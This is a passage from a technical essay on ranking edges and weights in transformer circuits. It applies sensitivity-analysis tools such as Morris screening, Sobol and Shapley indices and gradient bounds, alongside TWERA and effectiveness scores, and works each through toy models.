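where $y$ is the model's output and $\Delta$ is a fixed step. Each random path starts at one point and moves every input once, so $r$ paths through a model with $k$ inputs take $r(k+1)$ runs. Morris summarised each input by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its elementary effects. A large $\mu$ indicates a strong overall influence. A large $\sigma$ indicates that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the input interacts with others or because its own effect is nonlinear.

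An elementary effect is much like an edge score, with a random point in place of a prompt, and $\mu$ has the same weakness as the signed mean. In *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) replaced $\mu$ with $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute effects, because effects of opposite sign could cancel. One of their test functions is a product of 12 V-shaped terms, one for each input. Raising an input lowers the output on one side of the V and raises it on the other, so most inputs had a $\mu$ of zero. With $\mu^*$, 130 runs were enough to identify the important inputs.

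They also tried the method on a model of atmospheric sulphur chemistry with 56 inputs and five outputs. They used 570 runs to rank the inputs, then checked the bottom 14 with a separate analysis of variance. Together, those 14 accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each output. This is good evidence that averaging the size of effects can identify inputs that can be ignored, at least in this kind of model.

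Campolongo and colleagues also considered squares, but preferred absolute values because a few extreme effects distort them less. That is sensible if extreme values are accidents, but in a circuit an edge may matter only because of its extreme values, as $R$ does.

Since $\mu$ takes no extra runs to compute, they recommend reading it alongside $\mu^*$. If both are large, the effect always has the same sign, and if only $\mu^*$ is large, the sign depends on the other inputs. Kramár and colleagues' cancellation ratio, $1 - |\mu|/\mu^*$, compares the same two quantities. Plotting $\sigma$ against $\mu^*$ is still common, according to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025).

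The standard deviation is harder to apply to circuits. Morris divides every effect by the step, so an input with a purely linear effect and no interactions has a $\sigma$ of zero. Edge scores are not divided this way. $R$ doesn't interact with anything, but its scores have a standard deviation of about 1 because corruption changes $R$ on some prompts and not on others.

Dividing by the step would fix this in the toy model. Whenever $R$ changes, its effect per unit is 10, while $B$'s effect per unit is $2C$, which varies with $C$. It would even distinguish $B$ and $C$ from $D$ and $E$, which have the same score table but don't interact, and whose effect per unit is always 2. But an edge in a transformer carries a vector of hundreds of numbers, and different prompts change it in different directions, so there is no single step to divide by.

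Later work on Morris's method shrank the step to zero, which turns elementary effects into derivatives. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys the results, including a proof that the mean squared derivative sets an upper limit on an input's total Sobol index. Kucherenko and Iooss criticise Morris's large steps for missing finer-scale behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually have the opposite worry, that a gradient at one point misses the effect of a full swap.

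### Weights between features

All these scores depend on a metric and a set of prompt pairs. Some researchers would rather describe how a model's parts are connected across all text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them. Its units, called features, are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later layers.

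The virtual weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is the overlap between what $i$ writes and what $j$ reads:

$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{i,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{j} \Big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two features, $W_{\text{dec}}^{i,\ell}$ is the vector that $i$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{j}$ is the vector that $j$ reads. If $i$ has activation $a_i$ on a prompt, it adds $a_i V_{ij}$ to the input of $j$ through the residual stream. $V_{ij}$ is the same on every prompt, but $a_i$ varies, so the contribution $a_i V_{ij}$ can still be averaged over prompts.

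Many virtual weights are meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. These accidental connections are called interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

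To filter these out, they multiply each weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target feature is active and 0 otherwise. It is the average contribution of $i$ to $j$, counting only the places where $j$ is active. Because weak activations often have no clear meaning, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

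$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

ERA and TWERA can differ greatly for rare features. Suppose $i$ and $j$ are active only on the same 1% of tokens, with activations of 2 and 3. ERA multiplies the weight by 0.02, while TWERA multiplies it by 2 because dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ cancels out the target's rarity.

Activations are never negative, so one feature's contribution to another always has the same sign and can't cancel out when averaged over prompts. The absolute value of ERA is therefore a mean absolute effect. But ERA measures the effect on the next feature, not on the model's output, so it doesn't show whether that feature helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

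Ameisen and colleagues found that sorting by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but they also list some weaknesses. Many extremely small virtual weights end up with strong TWERA values, so besides removing interference, TWERA substantially changes which connections look important. It also handles inhibition badly. A feature that switches another one off is rarely active at the same time as it, so more effective inhibition gets a lower score. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA depends on the dataset used to compute the statistics, which limits its use as a description of the weights themselves. The criticism is fair, though any method that uses real text to identify interference will have this dependence.

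### Does TWERA help predict what a feature does?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tested whether TWERA helps to predict a feature's causal effects. They began with two features that both seemed to represent the colour green, judging by the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the second had no effect. TWERA explained the difference, because it connected the first feature to later features for naming colours and the second to features for hexadecimal colour codes. Inhibiting the second feature did change the answer when they asked for green's hex value.

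They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. A normalised rank of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
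|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its top downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the test is small. With ten groups, moving the right feature from last place to first in a single group would improve the average by about 0.1, more than the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381. The test also didn't include downstream features ranked by raw virtual weight, so the gain could come from seeing downstream features at all rather than from how TWERA chooses them.

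### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a small transformer

A better test would compare the size of each weight's effect with whether it improves the model's predictions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) did this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using tiny networks such as one that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss, the error that training minimises, by more than a small threshold. They then tried to identify the real weights from measures that take less computation, including raw size and both kinds of expected attribution. The results looked much more promising when they counted how much of the total benefit each measure recovered instead of how many real weights it found, because missing a real weight with a tiny benefit does little harm.

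In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) moved from toy networks to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the model's computation exactly, because the model has no normalisation layers.

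They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions in either direction. Suppose a weight adds $u$ to the logit of token $j$, which the model gives probability $p_j$. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_j(1-p_j)\,u^2\big].$$

This measure averages squared effects, with a factor that discounts changes to tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1. Adding 1 to a token's logit counts for 0.125 if the token has probability 0.5, but only 0.0005 if it has probability 0.001. The general formula, for weights that affect many logits at once, uses the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. The formula estimates the distance between the model's predictions with and without the weight, in nats, the unit of loss.

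Helpfulness is a signed mean: the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. Helpful weights score above zero and harmful ones below. For small $u$, expanding the exact formula gives

$$\text{helpfulness} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[u\,(\mathbf{1}[j \text{ comes next}] - p_j)\big] + \text{effectiveness}.$$

The first term compares how often $j$ comes next with the probability the model assigns to it, in places where the weight is active. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately, it would bring this term to zero, and every weight would be as helpful as it was effective. But the model produces 331 million virtual weights from 2.9 million parameters, so improving one changes many others, and some end up harmful.

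For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights. Sorting by effectiveness instead of raw size replaces "utions" at the top with plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

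Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 nats for the full model:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing weights by raw size did far more damage at every level. But cutting the model to 1% of its virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, made its performance collapse.

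Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness for 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had helpfulness scores near zero, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, however, effectiveness couldn't separate the helpful from the harmful.

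Using helpfulness directly takes many tokens, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Even weights with a clearly positive average hurt on some tokens, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the averages for a sample of weights. They measured effectiveness for all 331 million weights in one pass, using about half as many tokens.

Keeping every helpful weight would not shrink the model much either, since 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that better scores won't help much and that the model needs to be broken into different parts. These results come from a single one-layer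 model, and neither score scales easily to large models.

### Choosing edges by size

Averaging sizes is best supported as a way to decide what to discard. The bottom 14 inputs of the chemistry model and the bottom 70% of the virtual weights were nearly irrelevant, even when taken together. This still needs checking for each model, because many small effects can add up.

High scores are harder to use, because they don't distinguish helpful edges from harmful ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the weights in Olah and colleagues' toy model and tested it by keeping the top weights and setting the rest to zero. At some sizes, the reduced network had a lower loss than the full one, because the ranking had put the harmful weights last. Ranking by the size of the effect would instead put a very harmful weight near the top.

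The same paper points out that scoring weights one at a time ignores the effect of changing several together. In the four-edge model, this makes the scores a poor guide to which edges to keep. On prompts where $R$ is inactive, the metric is 3 or $-1$. If a circuit keeps only $B$, one of the two edges with the largest mean absolute score, and every other edge carries its corrupted value, the metric becomes $-3$ or 1, which always has the wrong sign. Keeping both $B$ and $C$ gives 1 or $-3$, the same as keeping no edges. Keeping only $A$, which has half their score, reproduces the full model's output on these prompts. This is because corruption flips both $B$ and $C$, leaving their product unchanged.

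## Dividing the output's variance among edges

A large mean square shows that an edge moves the metric a lot, but not whether it does so alone or only together with other edges. In the four-edge model, $A$ and $R$ act alone, while the effect of $B$ depends entirely on $C$. A method from uncertainty quantification, the field that produced Morris's elementary effects, separates the two cases by dividing the variance of a model's output into one part for each input acting alone and one part for each combination of inputs.

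An input can have a share of the variance only if it varies. On clean prompts $A$ is always $+1$, so its share would be zero however much the model relies on it. Suppose instead that the dataset mixes two kinds of prompt, so that $A$, like $B$ and $C$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $R$ is still 1 on one prompt in a hundred, and all four edges are independent. The variance of $Y = A + 2BC + 10R$ is then 5.99.

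### Separate effects and joint effects

The method first rewrites the output $f$ as a sum with one term for every subset of the $d$ inputs:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \cdots + f_{1\ldots d}(x_1, \ldots, x_d)$$

This is the functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"), also known as the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition. Each term is what a group of inputs reveals about the output beyond what smaller groups already reveal:

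$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0,$$

and so on for larger groups.

In the four-edge model, the constant $f_0$ is 0.1, the average contribution of $R$. Learning that $A = +1$ raises the expected metric to 1.1, and learning that $A = -1$ lowers it to $-0.9$, so $f_A = A$. In the same way, $f_R = 10R - 0.1$. Learning $B$ alone leaves the expected metric at 0.1, because $C$ is equally likely to have either sign, so $f_B = 0$, and likewise $f_C = 0$. Learning both $B$ and $C$ gives an expected metric of $0.1 + 2BC$, so $f_{BC} = 2BC$. All other terms are zero.

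Averaging any of these terms over one of its inputs, with the others held fixed, gives zero. For example, $2BC$ averages to zero over $B$ whatever $C$ is. *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss, 2019) explains that this condition makes the decomposition unique and its terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. The product averages to zero because some input appears in only one of the two terms, and averaging over that input already gives zero.

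The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus cross terms, and here orthogonality removes every cross term. So the variance splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \cdots + \mathrm{Var}(f_{1\ldots d})$$

For the toy model, this is $5.99 = 1 + 0.99 + 4$. The 1 comes from $A$, the 0.99 from $R$ and the 4 from $B$ and $C$ acting together.

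Writing out every term is impossible for a real graph. Four inputs give 16 terms, but with GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the number of terms has 9,781 digits. Two summaries per input make the full list unnecessary.

### First-order and total indices

The first-order Sobol index of an input is the variance of its own term divided by the variance of the output. The total Sobol index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

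$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \sum_{u \ni i} \mathrm{Var}(f_u)$$

The second sum runs over all groups of inputs $u$ that contain $i$.

| Edge | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0.668 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0.668 |
| $R$ | 0.165 | 0.165 |

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we fixed that input. Fixing $B$ at $+1$ turns the metric into $A + 2C + 10R$, which still has a variance of 5.99, so $B$'s first-order index is zero. An input's total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed every other input. With $A$, $C$ and $R$ fixed, changes in $B$ produce a variance of 4.

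The difference between an input's total and first-order indices is the part of its influence that depends on other inputs. This difference is zero for $A$ and $R$, and equals the entire total index for $B$ and $C$. The total indices add up to 1.668 because they include the interaction of $B$ and $C$ twice, while the first-order indices add up to 0.332 because they leave it out.

People who build physical models use the total index to decide which inputs they can ignore. The decomposition guarantees that the share of variance involving any input in a group is at most the sum of the group's total indices, because that sum counts every relevant term at least once. If 30,000 edges each have a total index below one in a million, together they account for less than 3% of the variance. Neither the mean absolute score nor the first-order index gives such a guarantee. For example, $B$ and $C$ each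 have a first-order index of zero but together account for two-thirds of the variance.

### Total indices from patching

The definitions involve averages over every combination of inputs, but a formula from a 1999 paper by M. J. W. Jansen gives the total index from an experiment that circuit researchers will recognise. Take a prompt on which edge $e$ carries one value and everything else that affects the metric is $w$. Then pick a second prompt at random, the donor, and patch in its value of the edge, $e'$. The total index is

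$$T_e = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(e, w) - f(e', w))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The difference inside the square is the ordinary patching score, so the total index is the mean squared effect of patching in an independent draw, divided by twice the output's variance.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Hold $w$ fixed. The outputs $f(e, w)$ and $f(e', w)$ are then two independent draws from the same distribution.
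2. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance of their distribution. Here it is twice the variance that the edge causes while everything else stays fixed.
3. Average over $w$. The result is twice the average variance that remains when we fix everything except $e$, which is the numerator of the total index.

For the toy model, twice the output variance is 11.98, and the formula gives the same indices as before:

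| Edge | Chance that the donor's value differs | Change in the metric if it does | Mean squared effect | Divided by 11.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.167 |
| $B$ | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.668 |
| $C$ | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.668 |
| $R$ | 0.0198 | 10 | 1.98 | 0.165 |

The patched run also yields the first-order index, if we compare it with the donor's own run instead of the original one. Write $w'$ for everything else on the donor prompt. The donor's run has output $f(e', w')$ and the patched run has output $f(e', w)$, so the two share the edge's value and nothing more. The less they differ, the more that one edge determines the output:

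$$S_e = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(e', w') - f(e', w))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In practice, though, the first-order estimate is much noisier than the total-index estimate for unimportant edges. It is the difference between two large numbers, and with 1,000 pairs of prompts and a roughly Gaussian output, its standard error is a few percentage points. The average edge in a graph of 32,491 edges can't have a first-order index above about 0.003%, so its estimate would be almost entirely noise. The total index is an average of squared effects, so its error shrinks as the effects do, and an edge with no effect gets an estimate of exactly zero.

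*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of the formulas for the total index. The results of earlier comparisons had depended heavily on the chosen test function, sample size and input distribution, so this study chose all three at random. Jansen's formula was one of only two that were among the most accurate both at ranking the important inputs and at approximating the true indices. But the test models had between 3 and 100 inputs, so the result may not extend to graphs with tens of thousands of edges.

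### When the formula holds

The decomposition requires independent inputs and an output with finite variance (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012, *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests*). Any finite dataset satisfies the second condition. Patching an edge also requires choosing carefully what counts as an input and where the new value comes from.

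First, the edge has to be independent of everything else that affects the metric, including which answer is correct. Edges in a transformer don't fully meet this condition, because they all respond to the same prompt and later edges change when an earlier one is patched. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), the decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are dependent, and a Sobol index is no longer a percentage of the variance. The mean squared effect of a random patch still measures the size of the edge's effect, but dividing it by twice the variance doesn't give the edge's share of the variance.

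The replacement value also has to be an independent draw from the edge's own distribution. The pairs of clean and corrupted prompts in most circuit studies break this rule by design. In the toy model, designed corruption gave $A$ four times the mean square of $R$, but with random donors the two mean squares are almost equal, at 2 and 1.98. Both comparisons are valid, but designed corruption measures how the metric responds to one particular contrast, while random donors measure how much of the metric's variation across the dataset comes from each edge.

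Finally, the formula uses the exact effect of each patch. Gradients give only an estimate, but their relation to the indices is well understood.

### What gradients reveal about the indices

Suppose the inputs are independent and Gaussian, and input $i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Write $V_i$ for its first-order variance, $V_i^{\text{tot}}$ for its total variance (the two indices before division by the output's variance), and $\partial_i f$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Then

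$$\sigma^2 \big(\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f]\big)^2 \;\le\; V_i \;\le\; V_i^{\text{tot}} \;\le\; \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i f)^2\big]$$

Positive and negative gradients can cancel in the leftmost term of this chain of inequalities, the square of the mean gradient, but not in the rightmost, the mean of the squared gradients. These two terms correspond to rival aggregation rules, the signed average and the average of squares, and the first-order and total variances lie between them.

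The lower bound comes from fitting a straight line. $V_i$ is the variance explained by the best possible curve for predicting the output from input $i$, and a straight line can't explain more than that. For a Gaussian input, the slope of the best line equals the mean gradient, so the left-hand side is the variance that this line explains.

The upper bound comes from holding all the other inputs fixed, which makes the output a function of one Gaussian variable. The Poincaré inequality limits the variance of such a function to $\sigma^2$ times its mean squared slope, and averaging over the other inputs gives the right-hand side. Kucherenko and Iooss credit this bound to Sobol and Kucherenko and note that $\sigma^2$ is the smallest constant that works. Researchers call the mean squared gradient a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. For a function of a single Gaussian variable, the two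 outer bounds together are known as Cacoullos's inequality.

A product of two inputs shows how far apart the bounds can be. Let $Y = X_1 X_2$, where both inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, $X_1$ has mean 0 and $X_2$ has mean $m$. The gradient with respect to $X_1$ is simply $X_2$, so the lower bound is $m^2$ and the upper bound is $m^2 + 1$, which is also the variance of $Y$. As shares of the output's variance, the bounds for $X_1$ are:

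| Mean of $X_2$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% |

Both bounds are tight in each row, with the lower bound equal to the first-order index of $X_1$ and the upper bound equal to its total index. When $m$ is 3, $X_2$ is almost always positive, so raising $X_1$ nearly always raises the output and the signed mean captures most of its influence. When $m$ is 0, raising $X_1$ lowers the output as often as it raises it, so the signed mean captures none of its influence.

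The toy model's metric is also linear in each edge separately, and for such functions both bounds are exact for any input distribution. The gradient with respect to $B$ is $2C$. Its mean is 0, which equals $B$'s first-order variance, and its mean square is 4, which equals $B$'s total variance.

The bounds can be loose when the output is nonlinear in a single input. Take $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean gradient is zero, although $X$ is the only input and explains all of the variance. The upper bound is 4, twice the true variance of 2. So a mean gradient of zero doesn't prove that an edge acts through interactions, because the edge could have a nonlinear effect of its own.

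Roustant and colleagues improve the lower bound on the total variance by adding second derivatives. For each other input $j$, they add $\sigma_i^2 \sigma_j^2$ times the squared mean of $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. In the product example this derivative is always 1, so the extra term is 1 and the lower bound rises to the total variance. But GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so computing this term for all of them would take much more computation than computing gradients.

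### How far the upper bound can mislead

A loose upper bound can still safely identify inputs to ignore, because a small bound guarantees a small total index. Ranking the remaining inputs by their bounds is riskier. Lamboni and colleagues calculated both quantities for a test function with 20 inputs, which followed several different distributions. These are four of the results:

| Input | Total index | Upper bound from gradients |
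|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.165 | 7.98 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 1.53 |
| 9 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 14 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

Input 14 is clearly negligible by either measure. But input 5 has a far higher bound than input 9, although input 9's total index is more than three times as large. A bound above 1 is also uninformative, since no total index can exceed 1. The constant in the bound depends on the input's distribution, and according to Kucherenko and Iooss, the constant for input 5 isn't the smallest possible. The constant for input 3 can't be reduced, yet that input's bound is still about 48 times its total index.

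Heavy-tailed input distributions may not satisfy the Poincaré inequality, in which case it gives no bound. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) remedies this by weighting the gradients differently at different input values. The inequality also fails for an input that jumps between separate values, such as $R$, which is always 0 or 1. If the metric were flat near both values and rose steeply in between, the gradient would be zero at both, yet switching $R$ off would still lower the metric by 10. Saturated attention heads cause the same problem for EAP.

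For well-behaved edges, EAP does better than this suggests. With random donors, we can put EAP scores into Jansen's formula in place of the exact effects. If the edge's effect is linear, the result is exact. If the edges are independent and Gaussian, the upper bound above implies that the estimate is at least half the true total variance. For uniformly distributed inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss report a similar lower limit of 41%. The estimate can be too large by any factor, because small, rapid wiggles in the metric produce steep gradients but little variance.

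### Sharing interactions equally

Total indices count each interaction several times, so they don't divide the variance fairly among edges. In 2014, Art Owen proposed dividing it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's earnings among its members. Song, Nelson and Staum named the resulting shares Shapley effects in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016).

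If the values of the inputs are learned one at a time, in random order, each new value explains some additional variance. An input's Shapley effect is the average amount that it adds over all possible orders. In the toy model, $A$ always adds 1 and $R$ always adds 0.99. $B$ adds nothing if it comes before $C$, because its value is useless without $C$'s, but it adds 4 if it comes after. The two orders are equally likely, so $B$ and $C$ get 2 each. Divided by the total of 5.99, the Shapley effects are 0.167 for $A$, 0.334 for $B$, 0.334 for $C$ and 0.165 for $R$, which add up to one.

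Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state the general rule for independent inputs. The Shapley effect of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \ni j} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{|u|},$$

where $|u|$ is the number of inputs in the group $u$. So each part of the variance is split equally among the inputs that produce it. It follows that an input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total variances.

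Equal division suits a report on how much each edge contributes, but it is less suitable for deciding which edges to prune, where the total index is safer. Fixing $C$ removes none of the variance on average, and fixing every edge except $C$ leaves two-thirds of it, so $C$'s share of 0.334 matches neither result. Similarly, an edge in a ten-way interaction gets only a tenth of that interaction's variance, even if the interaction disappears without it.

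Calculating Shapley effects directly from the definition means evaluating $2^d - 1$ groups of inputs, by Owen and Prieur's count, where $d$ is the number of inputs. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduced the computation from $d! \cdot d$ to $2^d$, which is still far too much for a circuit graph. The sampling method in Goda's *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) is manageable because its computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For a circuit, this method would pick two prompts and replace the first prompt's edge values with the second's, one edge at a time in random order, keeping earlier replacements in place. An edge's credit is the change its replacement makes to half the squared distance from the starting output. This credit can be negative in a single pass, for instance when replacing $C$ undoes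 the effect of replacing $B$, but its average is the Shapley effect.

### The cost for a graph of 32,491 edges

The standard way to estimate Sobol indices is called pick-freeze, because it picks a new value for one input and freezes the rest. It runs the model on $N$ original samples and $N$ donors, then once more for each input in each original-donor pair, which makes $N(d+2)$ runs. Exact patching is the same experiment apart from the choice of donor, so it takes the same number of runs if the program saves and reuses the clean and corrupted runs. Méloux and colleagues count more, 65 million passes, because they allow two passes for each edge.

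| Method | Model passes per pair of prompts | Passes for 1,000 pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-freeze | 32,493 | 32.5 million | First-order and total indices |
| Exact patching with saved runs | 32,493 | 32.5 million | Exact scores for chosen pairs |
| Shapley sampling | 32,492 | 32.5 million | Shapley effects |
| EAP | 3 | 3,000 | Estimated scores, which can be squared |

According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all gradients in one backward pass takes at most four to six times as much compute as evaluating the model once. A researcher who already runs EAP could choose donors at random and average the squared scores to estimate total indices with almost no extra compute. These estimates would inherit EAP's errors, so it makes sense to use them to choose which edges to patch exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do with theirs. If 1,000 edges remain, patching them exactly on 1,000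 pairs takes about a million passes instead of 32.5 million.

Using fewer pairs also saves compute. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied Jansen's formula to image classifiers with only 32 pairs. They divided each image into 121 regions, masked the regions by random amounts, and estimated every region's total index from 3,936 passes. To test the results, they removed the highest-scoring regions first and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On the ResNet50V2 classifier, their method scored 0.121, where lower is better. Masking one region at a time scored 0.350, and integrated gradients, which use the model's internals, scored 0.123.

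The method did less well on text. When Fel and colleagues removed words from film reviews given to the language model BERT, masking one word at a time scored 0.531 and total indices scored 0.662 (lower is better). They explain that their random masks deleted half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the review's sentiment. Deleting far fewer words improved the total-index score to 0.527, so the choice of what to vary, and how much, can matter more than the choice of index.

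Thirty-two pairs would also be too few for an edge like $R$, whose value differs between two random prompts only about 2% of the time. There is a 53% chance that it differs in none of the 32 pairs and so gets a total index of zero.

### What squaring discards

Squaring a score removes its sign. If the metric were $-A + 2BC + 10R$, every index in the toy model would stay the same, even though $A$ would now lower the metric wherever it used to raise it. So a variance index can't distinguish the edges that help a model do a task from the attention heads in IOI that make the right answer less likely.

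Variance also doesn't depend on the metric's average level. An edge that moves the metric between 3 and 5 has the same variance as one that moves it between $-1$ and 1. If a positive metric means a correct answer, only the second edge changes whether answers are correct.

Fel and colleagues tried to restore the direction by giving each total index a sign, based on whether the classifier's score fell or rose when they masked that region alone. On difficult photographs from one dataset, they measured how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the right object. Adding signs raised this from 75.3% to 82.4% for one model but lowered it from 80.2% to 73.0% for another. On two other tests, where lower scores are better, signs improved BERT's score on the film reviews from 0.662 to 0.598 but worsened ResNet50V2's score on region removal from 0.121 to 0.145. Fel and colleagues suggest that signs help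 when an image contains several objects, because the largest variance may then come from an object other than the one in question.

The missing direction of an edge's effect can't be recovered from the signed mean of the same patching scores, because random replacements make that mean zero for every independent edge. Finding the direction requires a second set of runs with designed corrupted prompts. With EAP, this adds 3,000 passes for 1,000 pairs.

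## Variance indices inside transformers

Sobol's decomposition requires the edges to be independent, but in a transformer they aren't. If a researcher replaces one edge's value with its value from a random donor prompt and leaves the other edges unchanged, this may create a combination of values that the model never produces on a real prompt.

The second toy model, $Y = A + 2D + 2E + 10R$, shows how this affects the indices. $D$ and $E$ are always equal. With $A$ again equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, the variance of $Y$ is 17.99. There are three ways to work out $D$'s share of it, and they would agree if $D$ and $E$ were independent:

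| Way of measuring $D$'s share | $D$ and $E$ independent | $D$ and $E$ always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that disappears if we fix $D$ | 0.400 | 0.889 |
| Variance that remains if we fix every other edge | 0.400 | 0 |
| Jansen's formula with random donors | 0.400 | 0.222 |

Fixing $D$ also fixes $E$, so most of the variance disappears. Fixing the other edges also fixes $D$, so no variance remains. A random donor changes $D$ on half the prompts but leaves $E$ unchanged, so the metric takes values, such as 1 and $-1$, that it never takes on real prompts.

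Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single coordinates of an activation will eventually produce unnatural activations in almost any network. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is 41% further from the centre than the furthest natural activations. The only shape that avoids this problem is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

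Grant and colleagues also measured a shift away from natural activations in three common interpretability methods, none of which was edge patching. They stress that a shift doesn't make a method invalid. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and these may produce the behaviour that the researcher expected.

### A decomposition for dependent variables

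One remedy is the generalized functional ANOVA that Giles Hooker proposed in 2007, which still writes the output as a sum of terms. In the ordinary decomposition, any two terms are orthogonal, whereas Hooker requires only that each term be orthogonal to every function of just some of its variables. For example, the joint term $f_{DE}$ must be orthogonal to any function of $D$ alone or $E$ alone, but $f_D$ and $f_E$ can be correlated. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an optimisation problem of finding the terms whose sum is closest to the output, subject to that constraint.

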